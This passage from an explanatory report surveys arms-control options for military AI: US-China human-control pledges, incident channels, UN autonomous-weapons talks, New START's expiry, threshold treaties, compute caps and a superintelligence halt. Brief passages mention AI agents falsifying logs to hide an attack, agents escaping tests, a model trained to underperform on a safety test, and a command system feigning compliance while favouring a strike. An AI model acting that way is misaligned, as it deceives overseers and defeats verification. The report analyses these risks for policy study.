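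For technologies like these, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with them. A rule against AI attacks on power grids, for example, doesn't require anyone to inspect a model. But a violation becomes visible only after the damage is done, and the victim still has to work out who was responsible.

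## What arms control has been proposed, and what has been agreed?

No binding treaty limits military AI, and neither the United States nor China has promised to slow the development of AGI. Governments have instead made political promises, endorsed declarations and opened talks. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) explains why most of this is not arms control. Arms control restrains what states build or how they use it, usually with some way to check or enforce the limits. Confidence-building measures are voluntary and non-binding. They make rivals more transparent to each other and keep them talking, so that a misunderstanding is less likely to end in war. Lonergan classes the channels that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building because they restrain nobody's AI and include no verification. By her standard,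 the only arms control in the table is New START, a nuclear treaty that has expired.

| Measure | Who takes part | What they promised | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | People will decide on nuclear use | No |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | To discuss risks and set up a channel for incidents | Only whether the other side talks |
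| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | People will be involved in major military action | No, and no text exists |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | To test and supervise military AI | No |
| REAIM summit declaration, February 2026 | About 35 states, without the United States or China | To follow 20 principles | No |
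| UN weapons convention mandate, November 2026 | 128 parties | To develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years | Nothing to check yet |
| New START, 2011 to 2026 | United States, Russia | Limits on long-range nuclear forces | Yes, until inspections stopped in 2020 |

### Human control, from Lima to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording covers only the final decision, so AI may still be used to detect missiles, assess whether an attack is real and recommend a response. A president who accepted that recommendation after thirty seconds would still be complying with the agreement. Russia, whose arsenal is about as large as the American one, did not take part.

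Trump and Xi reached an agreement that went beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule is broader, and would seem to forbid the Phalanx gun from shooting at an incoming missile without an order. The second would let two navies' unmanned boats ram each other, as in the imagined crisis between Arland and Besmar, since few people would call that a major operation.

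Bessent also didn't explain how much a person has to do to be "involved". In Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, one officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. He was involved in every decision but could hardly have checked much in that time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must be left to people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

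No published text settles these questions. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is much vaguer than what Bessent described. The American government had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* covered the summit. At the end of November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). For now, the understanding rests on an American official's description of a private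 conversation, so Washington would find it hard to accuse a Chinese commander of breaking it.

According to the Chinese account, the two presidents also promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Bush and Gorbachev used "strategic stability" in 1990 to describe nuclear forces that neither side would gain by attacking. Beijing seems to mean something much broader. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability between the two countries. The United States and China could therefore sign a plan and later disagree about whether it covered arms sales to Taiwan.

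### The dialogue and the hotlines

The September agreement is better documented. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "SI" while the Chinese text keeps "AI", although the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term.

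Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affected nuclear command systems.

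Triolo also explained that each government first has to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, no government could have passed on a warning until OpenAI worked out that its own agents were involved.

The dialogue was due to take place in November, but neither government appears to have announced whether it did. Regular meetings would matter more than any single session. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need to get used to talking before they have to do it urgently. The best Cold War model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet warships stopped simulating attacks on each other. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, so they already knew each other when something went wrong.

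China and the United States are trying to set up a similar arrangement between their armed forces. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group of defence officials held its first meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon released no details of any specific agreement.

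Earlier US-China military hotlines have a poor record. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline, but used it little. Beijing has often shown its anger by cutting contact during a crisis, which is when Washington tends to want hotlines. A new memorandum will help only if China's leaders decide to keep contact open during crises.

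### Declarations open to more countries

States that endorse the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in February 2023, promise, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States dropped when it revised the text that November. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. The United States may also have trouble following it, because Defence Secretary Hegseth's order to put speed first leaves less time for testing.

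The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. At the first, in The Hague, dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint" that mentioned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only about 35 of 85 countries endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The summits can still develop useful rules for the countries that endorse them, but without the countries that have the most advanced military AI, they do little for stability between the great powers.

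The UN General Assembly's resolutions have much wider support. In December 2024, 159 countries voted for a resolution on military AI, with only Russia and North Korea against. A year later the Assembly passed one on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although the United States and Russia opposed it. Such resolutions are not binding and are useful mainly as a record of where governments stand. The American position has hardened since 2023, when the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It voted against a later one in 2025.

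### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons, is the main forum for rules on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". Its members had discussed these weapons for more than ten years when they met in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Because the convention works by consensus, a single objection can block a new rule.

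The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

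The convention's history gives some reason for hope. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. A year later they failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, so Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they finished a treaty in 1997. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and they too could negotiate outside the convention. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which was not bound by it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if the main military powers stayed out.

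Even a strong treaty would address only part of the stability problem. It might stop autonomous patrol boats from starting a fight, but it would not cover a planning program that advises a general or a model that looks for flaws in a rival's command system.

### Nuclear limits after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, though the actual numbers were somewhat higher because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. It also let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No treaty now stops either country from putting stored warheads back on missiles that have room for them, which would be a quick response if it came to fear that AI would make its forces easier to destroy.

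Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on the same day as the AI talks. They repeated the statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

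Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants deep American and Russian cuts first. A limit on AI computing would raise the same difficulty, because China would again be negotiating from a weaker position.

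Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, see New START's end as evidence that major powers will not soon open their military AI to each other. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, but that confidence-building could start now. They also think the treaty's end makes the risks more urgent, and they want AI researchers to develop verification tools before governments need them.

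### What both governments have ruled out

Trump told the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). On the same day, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules or narrow ones on military use. Either reading leaves little room for an international limit on development.

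China's refusal is less direct. Chinese officials dismissed the September calls for a slower pace, and Xi's proposals would spread AI more widely. In July he called for a "symphony of international cooperation" in place of a "solo performance by a single country". Beijing wants international rules, but mostly ones that would give China and poorer countries more access to the technology.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. If he is right, only the most modest of the following proposals have a chance of being agreed in the near future.

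### Notification backed by evidence

An incident channel could grow into a system of regular notices. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range missiles at least a day ahead, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. Two governments might also announce exercises with large groups of drones, or warn each other when AI agents escaped from a test. This would reduce the danger of accidental and inadvertent escalation. The only penalty for a state that stopped sending notices would be that it stopped receiving them.

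Fujimoto and Benz describe a problem peculiar to AI. Governments usually resolve an incident by explaining what went wrong and why it won't happen again, but they can do neither if nobody understands why a model failed. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that governments should set up ways to communicate about such failures before they deploy autonomous weapons.

A message also means little if an attacker would send the same one. In the earlier example of a crisis, a break-in by a rival's AI agents was about 95 per cent likely to be deliberate. Suppose the rival reports 80 per cent of its real accidents over the channel but also falsely claims an accident after 30 per cent of its attacks. Attacks are 20 times as common as accidents in the example, so once the message arrives, the chance that the break-in really was an accident is

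0.8 / (0.8 + 20 × 0.3) ≈ 12 per cent.

That is only a little better than the 5 per cent before the message. If the sender also had to hand over records that an attacker could fake 1 per cent of the time, the chance would be 80 per cent. But the Hugging Face agents reportedly tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so the records would have to come from equipment that the agents couldn't alter. A government might also hesitate to show them to a rival because they could reveal how its AI works.

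### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The Lima statement could become a treaty open to all nine nuclear-armed states. States that joined would promise not to let a machine order or carry out a nuclear launch without a person's decision. The promise would address the fear that a software error or a hacker could start a nuclear war, and would discourage states from building an updated version of the Soviet Dead Hand.

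Each country has a selfish reason to keep people in charge of its weapons as promised, because its own leaders want to control them. Fujimoto and Benz add that a country should want its enemies to keep people in charge too, since a human opponent is probably less dangerous than a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion. States might therefore comply even though inspectors could not check whether they did.

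For the same reason, such a treaty might change very little. Most of the danger lies in the steps before the decision. The Pentagon's plan for linking its sensors and commanders, known as JADC2, relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of its aims is to integrate nuclear command systems. A president would then decide based on a picture AI had assembled. Fujimoto and Benz also imagine a command system that appears to its operators to comply perfectly with safety procedures while its actual reasoning favours a strike.

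A stricter treaty could require countries to confirm any warning of an attack by a method that does not use AI. That would protect against the failure in the imagined crisis, where two programs trained on the same tampered images agreed with each other. But it might make a country slower to recognise a real attack, and governments that already fear a first strike would resist it most.

### Leaving second-strike forces alone

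Another kind of agreement would ban states from using AI to undermine each other's ability to retaliate. They might promise not to break into a rival's nuclear command systems or track all of its missile submarines at once. Such a pledge would directly address crisis stability. It resembles Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack AI programmes, but it would protect nuclear forces instead.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, even in years when they fought. The agreement covers installations such as reactors, not missile forces. Attacks on those installations are easy to see, whereas an intruder in a command network may stay hidden for years.

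A state that did find an intruder would know that somebody had broken the pledge, whereas without a pledge it might dismiss the intrusion as ordinary spying. This could deter intruders in peacetime but make a crisis worse, because a government that found old malware would have more reason to think an attack was coming. The only way to punish a violation would be to intrude in return, which would leave both countries less secure.

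The United States would also have to change its nuclear strategy. It acknowledges that its war plans include strikes on enemy nuclear forces, and it has never formally accepted that it is vulnerable to China's nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would like it to do so, since their idea of asymmetric stability depends on that acceptance. Members of Congress who want better missile defences would probably call accepting vulnerability surrender.

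Limits on visible equipment would be easier to check than promises about intentions. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each country to two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. The radars and launchers were visible to satellites. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. A similar agreement today might limit large networks of undersea sensors, though states would argue over which sensors were for science or fishing.

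### Shared safety standards

Governments could address the race to the bottom on safety by agreeing on tests that every advanced model must pass and sharing methods for keeping AI under control. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the risks of advanced AI call for international cooperation, but they did not agree on any standards.

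A government could enforce the tests through trade by barring companies from selling any model that failed, much as aviation authorities keep unsafe aircraft out of their airspace. Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel would use a similar threat of exclusion. But such threats would put little pressure on an armed force that built or bought its models at home. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect Washington and Beijing to discuss technological cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic first step was for each side to describe how it sees the risks.

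Better safety could also encourage racing. In the payoff tables used earlier, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would still race only if the harm the race caused, *c*, was below 2. Suppose two countries are in the assurance game, where *c* is 3, and new safety methods reduce it to 1. If they would have raced anyway, each country's payoff rises from 3 to 5. But if they would have trusted each other and held back, they now race, and each gets 5 instead of 6. Since trust between Washington and Beijing is low, sharing safety methods probably does more good than harm. Combining it with some restraint on speed would be safer still.

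### A treaty that takes effect at a threshold

Arms control usually moves much more slowly than AI. The first American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons lasted 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows about 180-fold in that time. The AI systems that existed when a treaty was signed would then be very different from those the diplomats first discussed.

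Under a threshold treaty, governments would agree now on warning signs, such as a model that can carry out AI research without people, and on what they would do when a model reached one. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a version of this in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would need audits of their models and security, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause work that it judged too risky. Such a treaty would impose few burdens until somebody approached the threshold, so governments that doubt AGI is near would give up little by signing it.

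It addresses the fear of a sudden shift in power, which can lead to a preventive attack. It could also give MAIM's critics the clear red line they want, with a pause rather than sabotage as the first response.

But the parties would need time to test a model, argue about the result and stop work. If that took nine months and AI capability doubled every four months, AI would be almost five times as capable by the time work stopped. The treaty would therefore need to set its trigger at about a fifth of the capability it was meant to prevent, and at that level more governments would call the danger imaginary.

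The leading country would also be the first to reach the threshold, and would have to stop just as it was about to gain an advantage. It might hide its best model, or train the model to do badly on the test. A rival government that knew this would hesitate to rely on the treaty. It could protect itself somewhat by requiring both countries to pause when either reached the threshold. That rule would make China more willing than the United States to accept a threshold, as long as American companies stayed ahead.

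### Caps on computing

A cap on the computing used for training would take effect at once and would not depend on tests of what a model can do. It would slow an arms race and give governments more time to respond. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking chips and sampling their records, though much of the technology for this is unfinished. Countries that make chips could refuse to supply a state that cheated. China would object that the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, which Washington has already used as a weapon.

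Fujimoto and Benz suggest capping only military AI, which would spare ordinary companies. They propose research into whether more computing increases specific military dangers, such as those of autonomous weapons and planning systems, more reliably than it increases the dangers of AI in general. Nobody has yet shown that it does. A larger problem is that armed forces increasingly use commercial models, which companies could still train without limit, so a cap on military training alone would miss most of the systems that matter.

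A general cap on computing would force the American and Chinese governments to decide how much each may have. A freeze at current levels would lock in a roughly seven-to-one American lead, while an equal limit at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up about six-sevenths of its computing. A cap on each training run, with no limit on a country's total, would avoid this dispute but would leave the United States able to run many more copies of the trained models.

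The great powers faced a similar choice over battleships in 1922, when Japan accepted three tons for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced it would leave the treaty. Navies also began competing to build large cruisers, because the treaty did not limit their number. Similarly, under a cap on training, companies would put more effort into better algorithms, which would gradually make the cap less effective.

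### A halt to superintelligence

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from November 2025, would close that gap by restricting research as well. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored smaller ones down to 10²². Members would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI.

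The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the computing that outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. At the chip speed used in the previous section, a run of that size would need only about 320 chips for 90 days. Those chips would draw less than half a megawatt, too little for satellites to detect, so the limit on clusters has to be very low. A cluster of 16 chips would need about five years for the same run.

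If the halt worked, it would remove most of the reasons for conflict described so far. States would not need to fear a rival's superintelligence, attack a rival's data centres or rush their own safety tests. The halt would not stop armed forces from misusing the AI they already have.

The ban on research would be the hardest part to police, because a better training method may be only a few pages of mathematics. It would also be the hardest to accept, because many scientists would see it as censorship. But without the ban, better algorithms would eventually let someone build a dangerous system with a few unregistered chips. MIRI admits that progress in AI could make its proposed limits inadequate, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

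There are some signs of support. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path" but did not call for a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and demanded a ban. But three days earlier, Trump had ruled out any attempt to "control or stifle" the technology.

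Under MIRI's draft, members could respond to a violation with trade restrictions, then sabotage and, in the extreme case, military strikes on AI facilities. If Washington and Beijing both wanted the halt, they could probably impose it on most other countries, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. If one of the two broke the agreement, the other would have to choose between letting the violation continue and attacking a nuclear power.
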